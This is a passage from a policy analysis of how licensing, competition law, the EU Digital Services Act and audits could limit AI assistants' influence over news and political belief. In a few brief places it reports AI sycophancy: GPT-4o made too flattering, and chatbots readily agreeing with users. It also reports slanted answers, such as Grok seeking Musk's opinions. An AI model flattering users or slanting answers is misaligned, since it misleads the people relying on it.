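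The Internet Licensing Collective goes further by selling a single licence to all its members' content. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* reports that Yahoo pays a fee tied to revenue, which the collective divides among the publishers whose work Yahoo's AI search engine uses. The collective keeps a separate pool for each AI company, so that a medical journal whose articles are valuable to a small health service doesn't share that income with every general news site.

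This arrangement answers some of the worries about cost. A new AI company with little revenue would pay little, which eases the Wikimedia Foundation's fear that licensing would shut such companies out. Publishers of all sizes can join without hiring lawyers. And because Yahoo pays a blanket fee, using work from one more small publisher should cost it nothing extra.

Denmark has tried the most united approach. Almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with Google and other search engines, and that no Danish news organisation has signed separately with OpenAI. OpenAI has not signed with DPCMO either. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google, for Gemini, do not dispute having trained on Danish content but will not pay for it. In February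 2026 DPCMO announced that it was suing OpenAI.

By staying united, publishers can therefore stop an AI company from dealing only with the largest of them, but they can't force it to deal with anyone. A provider can do without Danish articles, or use them and wait to be sued, more easily than a newspaper can do without income. For this reason, Brookings favours a statutory licence under which a regulator would set royalties and publishers could opt out and negotiate alone. Australia and Canada have already passed laws that push platforms to bargain with news publishers.

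### A publisher with no licence

In a hypothetical case, two people in Leeds run a news site about disability benefit appeals. They know more about local decisions than the reporters at any national newspaper, but no AI company has licensed their work, and ChatGPT doesn't mention the site when a woman asks about her benefits.

Copyright gives the site a right to refuse copying, but the site can't use it to demand a place in the answer. If it can show that OpenAI copied its articles, it may have a claim, which in the United States will depend on the unsettled law of fair use. If it blocks OpenAI's crawlers, it will probably become even less visible. Contract law doesn't help either, because the site has no contract with OpenAI and the companies that do have no obligations to the site.

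General-purpose law would let the site sue for defamation if ChatGPT falsely told users that the site invented its stories. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT consulted every local news source, a consumer agency might act. Otherwise Dickinson's approach gives the site no remedy, because a company does not wrong a website by overlooking it. He might reply that this is the right result, since most websites have no claim to anyone's attention. That is a fair point about the site, but it doesn't help the woman, who needed to know what the site had reported.

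The licensing collective offers the site more. If the site joined and OpenAI took out a licence, ChatGPT could use the site's articles on the same terms as a national newspaper's. The site would earn little. If OpenAI paid $10 million into the collective's pool and the site supplied one in every 100,000 uses, an equal payment per use would give the site $100. The greater benefit is that OpenAI would no longer have a legal or financial reason to leave the site out.

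OpenAI would still choose what to retrieve and which articles to rank first. A statutory licence would have the same limit, since it lets AI companies use a publisher's work and requires them to pay when they do. Dragomir warns against treating copyright licensing as the whole solution because media pluralism also depends on which sources people can see. Brookings would add explicit requirements to include local and independent media, similar to the "must-carry" rules that make television distributors carry certain channels. With such a rule, the woman in Leeds might see the site, but a public body would first have to decide which sites qualify.

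## Applying competition and market-access law

Competition law can sometimes force an AI company to deal with publishers. Publishers who bargain together can't do that, though they can refuse to deal with the company. A court or authority can order a dominant company to end a contract, share data or open a product to rivals. Newer market-access rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom let regulators impose such orders without first proving an abuse. These powers mostly affect who can supply answers, and only indirectly affect their content.

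### The four steps of a case

Suppose a regulator finds that one company's assistant gives slanted answers about disability benefits and wants to bring a competition case. It begins by defining the market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes for one another. The usual method is to ask whether one firm selling all of them could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent, which would add a dollar to a $20 subscription. If too many customers would go elsewhere, the market must be wider. With a free assistant, the regulator can ask whether people would leave if the quality fell slightly. But people who can't detect a slant won't leave because of it, so the test could miss even a large slant.

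The regulator then has to show that the company dominates this market, usually from its share and the obstacles that newcomers face. EU courts presume dominance at a lasting share of 50 per cent, and American courts usually want more. A company with 30 per cent would rarely count as dominant, but influence over belief has no such threshold. If 30 per cent of ten million evenly divided voters use the company's assistant, and it moves one user in 200 from one side to the other, the result is a majority of 30,000.

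Dominance is legal in itself, so a case must also prove abuse, which means keeping rivals out or, in the EU, exploiting customers or suppliers, for instance by imposing unfair terms. A company doesn't keep anyone out by tilting its own assistant's answers. The American law professor Maurice Stucke, in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, points out that a monopolist acting alone can lower its editorial quality without breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

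American officials sometimes argue that competition law protects ideas. In 2025 the Justice Department told a court, in a case against the Washington Post, that the Sherman Act covers agreements that restrict the type or quality of information on offer. That theory requires an agreement between companies, so it would not cover an AI provider that edits a system prompt on its own. When the department stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster in 2022, it said the merger would have reduced the diversity of stories and ideas, but it won the case by showing that authors of likely bestsellers would get smaller advances.

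The last step is the remedy, which has to fit the violation. If a company kept rivals out with exclusive contracts, a court can end the contracts and try to undo their effects. That violation gives the court no basis for ordering the company to make its AI system's answers balanced.

### The American case against Google

The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts under which it paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021 alone. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used the contracts to illegally maintain a monopoly in general search, where it has a share of roughly 90 per cent.

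The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its browser. Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2025 was much milder:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- It may still pay for default placement, although Mehta later limited default contracts to one year.
- It keeps both Chrome and the Android operating system.
- It must give "qualified competitors" some data on how people use its search engine and a single snapshot of data from its index, and must sell them search results for a limited time.

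Generative AI was a major reason for this restraint. Mehta wrote that its emergence "changed the course of this case". He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. There was some evidence for this, since Google searches in Apple's Safari had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years. But Google's total American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent after it introduced AI Overviews. Apple was also one of the companies best able to support a rival to Google. By March 2026, as KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, noted in comments to the British regulator, Apple had agreed to use Google's Gemini in a new version of Siri.

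News publishers could opt out of having their articles used to train and ground the Gemini app. But they wanted a remedy because they could keep those articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether, and most relied too heavily on search traffic to do that. Other AI companies had to negotiate for similar material, while Google got it for nothing. The government and the states therefore proposed letting publishers stay in search while refusing AI uses product by product.

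Mehta accepted that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but he rejected the proposal. No publisher had testified, and the case concerned Google's contracts with the companies that distribute its search engine. He also declined to ban Google from favouring its own products or retaliating against companies that used the remedies. Publishers supply the material search depends on, but they don't compete with Google in search and weren't paid to distribute its search engine, so the case could do little for them.

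Stucke says the ruling failed to stop Google from using its power in search to benefit its AI. He slightly overstates this, because the ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app. But nothing in the ruling prevents Google from grounding Gemini's answers in better search results than it sells to the makers of other assistants. Google appealed in early 2026, as did the federal government and several states, which wanted stronger remedies.

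### Why rivals may need Google

Stucke's main argument concerns grounding, the use of search results to inform an assistant's answers. Assistants need it to answer questions about recent events, and better search results improve the answers. Search engines improve by recording what people search for and click on, and Google has far more of these records than anyone else. Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect what Google collects in 13 months. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing during one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing.

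Rival assistants therefore have to buy results from Google or use weaker ones. Google can charge them more, limit their queries, give them worse results than Gemini gets, or refuse to supply them. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. Google once estimated that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to build a comparable search engine. Stucke concludes that assistants will probably entrench Google's monopoly rather than weaken it.

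If AI assistants widely relied on Google for search results, influence over belief would become more concentrated. Stucke says that Google typically passes a model only the first ten results. A newspaper on the second page would then be missing from the results that all these assistants receive, and users would have no list of results to check for it.

To illustrate the gap, Stucke asked three assistants in October 2025 to review a blog post that mentioned the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk the month before. ChatGPT and Claude treated Kirk as still alive, and only Gemini recognized that he was dead. But a single question can't show whether an assistant failed because it had no good index or because its software didn't run a search. Stucke also quotes Claude agreeing, after he had explained the error, that Google's index gave Google an advantage, but this is weak evidence because chatbots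 readily agree with their users.

OpenAI's growth is better evidence, and it counts against Stucke's view. After Google turned it down, OpenAI started building its own index. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU by March 2026, so Google's refusal didn't shut OpenAI out. A start-up without OpenAI's money would find it much harder to build an index, so Stucke may be right about later rivals even if he is too pessimistic about OpenAI.

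### Competing for attention

Stucke also doubts that more competition would leave people better informed, because many online companies sell advertising and earn more the longer people stay. He cites a study of about 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which users were 70 per cent more likely to share false stories than true ones. In a separate experiment with 742 social media users, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Those users spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook and 22 per cent more on platforms where the extension did nothing. A company that cleaned up its service would therefore lose users to one that didn't, and adding another competitor would increase this pressure.

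Stucke would first restrict advertising based on personal data, through privacy and consumer law, and only then use antitrust to bring in more rivals.

His evidence comes from social media, whereas many AI assistants earn money from subscriptions, and a customer who pays for correct answers has some reason to leave when the answers are wrong. An assistant's closest equivalent to a toxic post is probably flattery, and companies competing for users' approval could easily repeat OpenAI's mistake of making GPT-4o too flattering.

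A market can inform people badly without giving anyone much power over them. If ten assistants with different owners all flattered their users, the public might end up overconfident and poorly informed, but no owner could tilt a national election alone. A regulator who worries mainly about concentrated influence therefore still has a reason to want more competitors, provided that they don't all rely on the same search index for their answers.

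### Sharing Google's search data in Europe

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act targets Google's data advantage by requiring the company to share anonymised data on searches, clicks, views and rankings with other search engines. Almost no one accepted Google's first offer. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the offer left out between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision that specifies what Google must provide.

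Chatbots that search the web now qualify for the data if their search service has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and has operated there for two years. Companies less than two years old can instead qualify with more than €50 million in investment. All of them must pass an independent audit before they get any data and every year afterward. They may use the data to improve search, including the search results they base their answers on, but not to train general-purpose models or systematically copy Google's results. Google can charge roughly its cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, though it may be able to charge the very largest companies more.

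Two of the privacy safeguards limit how useful the data is for news. Google can withhold each query for seven days after someone types it, so rivals can't use the data to see what people are searching for on the day a story breaks, which is when Stucke thinks Google's advantage matters most. Google must also remove queries that contain rare terms such as full names, and put every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, so searches about a little-known councillor in Leeds may well disappear.

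The data could also make rivals' search results more like Google's. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so records of their clicks partly reflect Google's ordering of the results. An engine that learns from these records may rank websites in a similar order. The Commission's ban on systematic copying addresses deliberate imitation, but it would be hard to apply to a resemblance that nobody intended. The decision may therefore do more to increase the number of companies that choose sources than to increase the variety of sources chosen.

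Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports that Google appealed on 28 September, arguing that poorly anonymised searches could expose people's health and relationships. DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, called the safeguards sound. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google has also asked the court for interim relief. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* notes that national data protection authorities also have power over this processing, and that the decision doesn't settle what happens if one of them finds the safeguards too weak.

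### Android and WhatsApp

A second EU decision of the same date concerns phones. About 60 per cent of the EU's users have an Android device, on which assistants that compete with Google's can use only some functions. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, much as they now say "Hey Google", and let it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat. Google must make these changes from July 2027. Google has appealed against this decision too, saying that it could weaken security.

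Both decisions enforce duties that have bound Google since March 2024, so nearly three years will have passed before rivals get usable search data.

The Commission acted faster over WhatsApp, using ordinary competition law. Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia through WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then barred rival AI providers, leaving only its own assistant. It later offered to let them back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for competitors to survive.

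The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore free access. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue for disobeying it. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that in its full decision the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban.

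The case follows the four steps closely. Meta's apparent dominance is in messaging apps, the harm is to competition between AI assistants, the abuse is the exclusion, and the temporary remedy restores the earlier terms. The Commission did not have to consider what Meta's assistant tells people. The order may still affect what they believe, because people who do most of their messaging on WhatsApp can again choose which assistant to use there.

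### British rules for AI summaries

The UK has gone furthest in regulating AI answers through market-access law. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose tailored rules called conduct requirements. The first came on 3 June 2026 and gives publishers much of what Mehta refused them. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers control how its generative AI uses their search content and to explain that use. Mann (2026) reports in *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out* that Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI results and has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes.

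This rule could make the answer in Leeds worse. AI Overviews drew on the BBC for about half of IPPR's queries, and could no longer do so if the BBC used its new right to withdraw. The BBC would gain bargaining power, and its journalism might benefit later if Google paid for a licence, but until then readers would lose a source. The links are more clearly useful to readers, although few people click on links in AI summaries.

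An opt-out also helps only publishers who feel safe using it. Google introduced one in Türkiye on 31 August 2026. BASEAK's *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026) reports that publishers there still feared losing their place in ordinary search results, despite Google's assurances. The Turkish competition board decided that a publisher's staying in the AI features did not prove free choice, and in October it ordered Google to set conditions for using publishers' content. The CMA has said that it may propose measures on payment if its own rule doesn't secure a fair exchange.

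Two more British rules followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) lets people have their search history sent to another company free of charge. The CMA also consulted in September on a rule about users' choice of search service and published the responses on 26 October.

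KGI criticised the CMA's draft rules for doing little to open distribution, make critical data available or let rivals buy Google's search results, and most of that criticism still applies. A person can move her own search history, but a new search engine needs records from millions of people. Unlike the EU's decision, the British rules don't provide those records.

### Could ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

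The European Commission has designated Google and Meta as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, but not OpenAI. The Act applies to a list of services that includes search engines and virtual assistants but has no category for generative AI. Before it could designate OpenAI because of ChatGPT, the Commission would have to decide which listed service ChatGPT is. ChatGPT already counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that is a separate law with separate duties.

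The law then presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

1. It has had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
3. It has met the second test in each of the last three years.

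ChatGPT's search function easily meets the user threshold. But OpenAI launched it only in late 2024, so if the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, the three-year test is the obstacle. The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation if it foresees that the company will soon hold an entrenched position. OpenAI would presumably argue that competition from Gemini, Claude and other assistants makes this unlikely.

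If OpenAI were a gatekeeper for search, it could not rank its own products above other companies' in ChatGPT's results. Like Google, it would have to share its search data with competitors and let users take their own data elsewhere. These duties might help a small assistant considerably. But OpenAI would not break any of these rules if ChatGPT's answers favoured one political party, unless they also favoured OpenAI's own products.

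### What each remedy would change, and its price

The strongest remedy is separation, which forbids a company to own two businesses whose interests conflict. In 2021 members of both American parties introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Stucke would revive. As he reads it, the act would bar Google from running both the leading search engine and an AI model that relies on that engine for grounding. This would remove Google's reason to give Gemini better results than its rivals. It would also put two owners where there is now one, which is what Baker wanted for newspapers and broadcasters. But every assistant might still buy its results from the separated search company, whose ranking would matter as much as before. Separation would also deprive users of products that work well because one company designed both parts. And it can be very slow. The government sued AT&T in 1974,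 and the break-up came in 1984.

A non-discrimination rule lets the company keep both businesses but requires it to treat others as it treats itself, and to treat similar customers alike. A companion bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped Google from grounding Gemini on better search results than it gives competitors. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and Stucke now hopes the states will act.

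This remedy comes closest to regulating what people read, particularly in the British version, because ranking determines which sources an answer uses. A ranking criterion can be objective and still favour the same large newspapers, for instance if it ranks sites by how many others link to them. Somebody also has to judge whether a ranking discriminates, which gives officials a way to put pressure on news companies. In February 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, sent Apple a warning letter over reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. A fair-ranking rule would give an official with similar concerns a stronger legal basis for such a letter.

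Interoperability means making a product work with competitors' products, as in the Android and WhatsApp decisions. It weakens the advantage of being the default. Suppose that 80 per cent of ten million voters use the assistant that came with their phone, and that its slant changes the vote of one user in 200, or 40,000 votes in total. If easier access to rivals cuts the default assistant's share to 60 per cent, the figure falls to 30,000, as long as the rivals don't lean the same way. The main drawback is weaker security, because an assistant that can read messages and act inside other apps can do serious damage, and opening those functions to more companies gives attackers more ways in.

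Data portability lets a person take her records with her when she changes provider. For assistants, the most valuable records would be the memory of past conversations, which the British rule on search history doesn't cover. If portability included that memory, someone who had told one assistant about her health for two years could switch to another without starting again. But she wouldn't switch because of a slant she can't see. Switching would also give another company an intimate profile that it could use to persuade her.

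### Planning for fast technical change

Competition cases often move more slowly than the technology they concern. The American government sued Google in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and when Judge Mehta chose a remedy five years later, he had to predict how AI would change search. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, conclude from such experiences that authorities should act early, because keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. Goldstein and Salib, who doubt that AI is a natural monopoly, would reply that authorities who act early have to rely on guesses.

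Ioannis Lianos, a competition scholar who has led Greece's competition authority, treats the digital economy as a complex system in *Competition Law for the Digital Era* (2019). Companies in it compete across whole ecosystems and try to control bottlenecks, and he thinks competition authorities miss much of this when they study one product market at a time. His approach suits AI answers, since the bottleneck may be a search index or a phone's default setting even when the assistants compete hard. But complex systems are hard to predict, which is a reason to prefer remedies that an authority can revise. The Commission will review the EU's search-data decision every two years and can reopen it if the facts change, whereas Mehta refused to order even periodic updates of Google's index data because he thought they went beyond curing the violation. Frequent revision, however, makes it harder for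 a start-up to raise money for a product that depends on access a regulator might change.

Daniel Crane, an American antitrust scholar, thinks planning of this kind may not be enough. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), he predicts that AI and related technologies will produce a few enormous companies and make the rules against collusion and exclusion ineffective. Competition has traditionally been valued partly because prices show what people want and which firms are efficient, but he expects AI systems to work this out without prices. Governments would then replace antitrust with a new kind of regulation that sets the objectives the AI systems pursue, for example by requiring them to maximise social welfare.

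Crane's prediction of extreme concentration is far from certain, given how closely cheap models have followed the leaders. His remedy also assumes that an AI system's objectives are easy to see even when its workings are not. Grok fits that assumption poorly, because xAI itself had to work out why Grok searched for Musk's opinions. A more serious problem arises with assistants that answer political questions, because a government with the power to set their objectives would have more influence over what people believe than any company it regulated.

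## Requiring risk assessments, audits and access for researchers

A government can regulate an AI provider's influence by making the company study its effects on the public, reduce the harmful ones and let outsiders check the work, without deciding what its assistant's answers should say. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes this approach, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission applied the Act's strictest rules to ChatGPT. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls ChatGPT the first generative AI service to come under those rules, although The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that X's chatbot Grok was already facing an investigation under the same law.

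### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an existing one. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers some questions by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest the classification. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because the software automatically searches the web when a question needs it.

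ChatGPT's classification depends largely on the phrase "in any format". A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a German legal blog, had argued in February that a written answer qualifies because the definition doesn't require links. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, raises the harder question of whether the Act suits ChatGPT at all. The Act governs intermediaries, which mostly carry other people's content, while ChatGPT writes its own, and EU lawmakers settled the definitions in 2022, when few people used chatbots. Another AI company could still take that argument to court, although challenges to designation have gone badly so far. The law professor Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that Amazon and Zalando both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed, though neither case was about AI.

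The EU classes a search engine as "very large" when it has at least 45 million monthly users there, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million over the six months to March 2026, the figure used for its designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September, more than four times the threshold.

### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

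The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company until January 2027 to comply. It must then:

- assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them;
- take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
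- give researchers data and explain its algorithms to regulators;
- set up a compliance department separate from the rest of the business;
- offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user;
- publish an archive of the advertisements it shows.

The systemic risks include harm to elections, civic discourse, public health and fundamental rights, and the Act names media pluralism among those rights. OpenAI therefore has to consider what happens to a country's news if ChatGPT mostly cites one publisher, even if every answer is accurate.

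The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. The maximum would be $780 million on revenue of $13 billion, roughly what OpenAI expected for 2025. The Commission can add daily penalties if a company ignores its decision, or accept binding commitments instead of imposing a fine.

But the Act doesn't make a slanted answer illegal. To penalise OpenAI over a slant, the Commission would have to show that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. The Act also gives no rights to the woman in Leeds, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. A woman in Dublin with the same question would benefit only if the assessments led OpenAI to change something.

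### Conversations that never search the web

OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. In many conversations, the model answers from what it learned in training without searching. In December 2025, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether it would treat search and conversation as one service or two, and what gaps would result if it chose two (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*).

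The designation didn't settle which of ChatGPT's functions OpenAI's risk assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, and if ChatGPT searches the web to answer two in five political questions, OpenAI could leave its answers to the other three out of its risk assessment.

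Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a way to close the gap. Article 34(1) of the Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one. The technology supports this reading, because the same post-training shapes a model's answers with or without search results, and some of the same standing instructions probably apply too. OpenAI therefore can't properly explain a slant in its search answers without examining the chatbot. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will have power to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which is encouraging but leaves the scope open.

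Even a broad reading would not cover smaller assistants. Suppose a rival assistant has 60 million users in the EU, and 40 million of them use its search function in a given month. It would fall below the threshold, although it may influence more people than a designated search engine with 50 million users.

### What a competent assessment would contain

The Act doesn't prescribe a method for measuring risks to elections or media pluralism. Dragomir sets out a protocol for auditing the sources that assistants use, and earlier tests of chatbots suggest additions to it.

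Assessors first need a fixed set of questions. Dragomir proposes asking every major assistant the same questions, in each national language, about national and local politics, elections, courts, health, public spending and minority communities. Some tests should run over several turns of conversation, as NPR's did. Dragomir would also let regulators keep questions private where publishing them would help companies game the audit.

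Assessors should then ask the questions through real people's accounts, as in the Princeton audits. The volunteers should include supporters of different parties and people on both free and paid plans. Switching memory off doesn't remove every personal influence on the answers because, as Olaizola Rosenblat observes, someone may reveal her job, health and politics in a single session, and the chatbot will use them in later answers. So assessors should ask some questions at the start of a conversation and others after the volunteer has talked about herself.

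Auditors and researchers also have to repeat each question, because a model can answer it differently each time. If ChatGPT cites an Irish newspaper in 30 per cent of its answers to a question, 100 runs will usually give a figure within 9 percentage points of that, and 1,000 runs a figure within 3. If a regulator compared two assistants using ten runs each, the difference it found would mostly be due to chance.

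Slant needs a baseline that the assessors choose before they see any results. One option is to write each question twice, changing only which party proposed the policy. Raters who can't see which assistant wrote the answers score how favourable each one is to the proposal, from −3 to +3. If aᵢ is the score when party A proposed policy i, and bᵢ the score when party B did, the average slant over n policies is

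S = (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

A result of zero means only that the assistant treated the parties alike on average. If it favours party A by 2 points on tax and party B by 2 points on immigration, S is still zero. The assessors should therefore publish results for each subject and count refusals separately. They should also check accuracy, because an assistant can treat both parties alike by telling the same falsehood about each. The test would also miss a slant unrelated to party labels, such as leaving out one side's best evidence.

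The basic measure of media pluralism is a count of sources. Dragomir would record whether each answer has working links, what kinds of organisation they lead to, and whether local and public-service media appear. He treats some patterns as warning signs, such as an assistant that cites ministries but few independent journalists on a disputed policy, or one that cites English-language sources for questions in another language. The number of outlets alone can mislead. If one newspaper gets 70 per cent of the citations and three others get 10 per cent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the percentage shares, is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by that gives 1.9, so readers get about as much variety as from two newspapers cited equally.

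Finally, OpenAI would need to keep a dated log of changes to its models, system prompts, search suppliers and licences. Without one, it can be hard for outsiders to tell why a system's output has changed. In Germany, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested Google's AI Overviews in September 2025 and found several that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. In later tests, summaries on political subjects appeared less often. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the drop might have been a response to a complaint the group had helped to file, or might have had another cause. With a log and access to the old versions, an auditor could put the same questions to the versions from before and after each change.

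All of this measures the AI system's answers, but the Act does not clearly require OpenAI to run randomised tests that would show whether a change affects users' beliefs.

### Five layers and three levels of visibility

No regulator can inspect everything that shapes an answer, so Dragomir proposes an order for inspection. He divides the infrastructure behind automated answers into five layers: training data, models, compute, interfaces and alignment. By alignment he means the training and policies that determine what a system will say, refuse or treat as authoritative, which includes most post-training. He thinks training data, interfaces and alignment directly affect which sources and views people encounter, while compute and models set the conditions for offering an assistant at all.

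Applied to these layers, his three tiers of visibility (observable, partly observable and mostly hidden) look roughly like this:

| Layer | What regulators can see now, at least in part | What needs disclosure or an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Announced licences, publishers that block crawlers | Full datasets, contract terms |
| Models | Some products' dependence on another company's model | Confidential supply agreements |
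| Compute | Major cloud partnerships | Confidential cloud contracts |
| Interfaces | Cited sources, links, some effects on publishers' traffic | Companies' own usage records |
| Alignment | Patterns in answers to repeated questions | Internal policies, training decisions, unpublished system prompts |

Dragomir would start with interfaces, because a regulator can survey users and test answers without anyone's permission. He suggests spending the first year on a baseline and the second on trends, and connecting the results to enforcement in the third. Each year, the regulator would confidentially survey publishers on whether they have licences, block crawlers or get traffic from AI systems. It would also publish a register of the main assistants, the models they depend on and their known licensing deals.

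This is a sensible plan for a media regulator with a small budget, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Dragomir drew up plans for seven countries but did not collect the data. A regulator that starts with what is visible could also spend two years counting links while a provider changes its system prompt every week. The EU can move faster on ChatGPT because the DSA already lets the Commission demand explanations of how the service works.

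Dragomir also warns that a government could use this kind of monitoring to pressure independent media or define "trusted sources" in its own favour. He wants an independent body to run it, with a public method and a right of appeal.

### What researchers can ask for

The DSA also lets outside researchers request data from companies under two rules. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that Article 40(12) covers data anyone can see on a service. Researchers apply to the company, which must respond without undue delay. Article 40(4) covers internal data, which researchers request through a national regulator that vets them and their project.

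AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for internal data in October 2025, the week that Article 40(4) took full effect. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI Overview. Only Google has those records, which would help show whether the summaries are taking readers and income from news publishers. AlgorithmWatch had first tried to use the rule in February 2024, for a study of chatbots before the European elections, but implementation problems held it up for 20 months, until long after the elections. Italy's media regulator has since asked the Commission to examine the same Google features, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

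From January, researchers can make similar requests about ChatGPT. The most useful data would be the share of political questions that trigger a search, the sources that the software retrieves but doesn't cite, and the results of any tests OpenAI runs before changing ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would have to order the company to hand over this data. A mid-2026 legal briefing on Mondaq said that process was at a very early stage and that the regulator had not yet issued such an order.

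Public data is harder to define for a chatbot than for a social network, because normally only one person sees a ChatGPT answer, whereas everyone can see a post on X. The closest equivalent to public data access might be a right to send ChatGPT large numbers of automated questions. Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* reports that, in the Commission's view in its decision against X, eligible researchers may collect public data by automated means without the platform's permission, and a wait of more than two months counts as undue delay. The decision could support a right to automated questioning of chatbots, but this is untested.

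X has stubbornly resisted giving researchers access to its data. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and found that it accepted only 4.7 per cent of their requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, stress that the court recognised an individual right to the data and let researchers sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over the German election because it waited too long to sue. X has since promised free access and faster decisions, but Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, says that researchers can only find out whether it will keep these promises by applying.

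### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

ChatGPT also falls under the EU AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems whether or not they search the web. Its most relevant rule is the ban on manipulation in Article 5, which has four main elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
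3. As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

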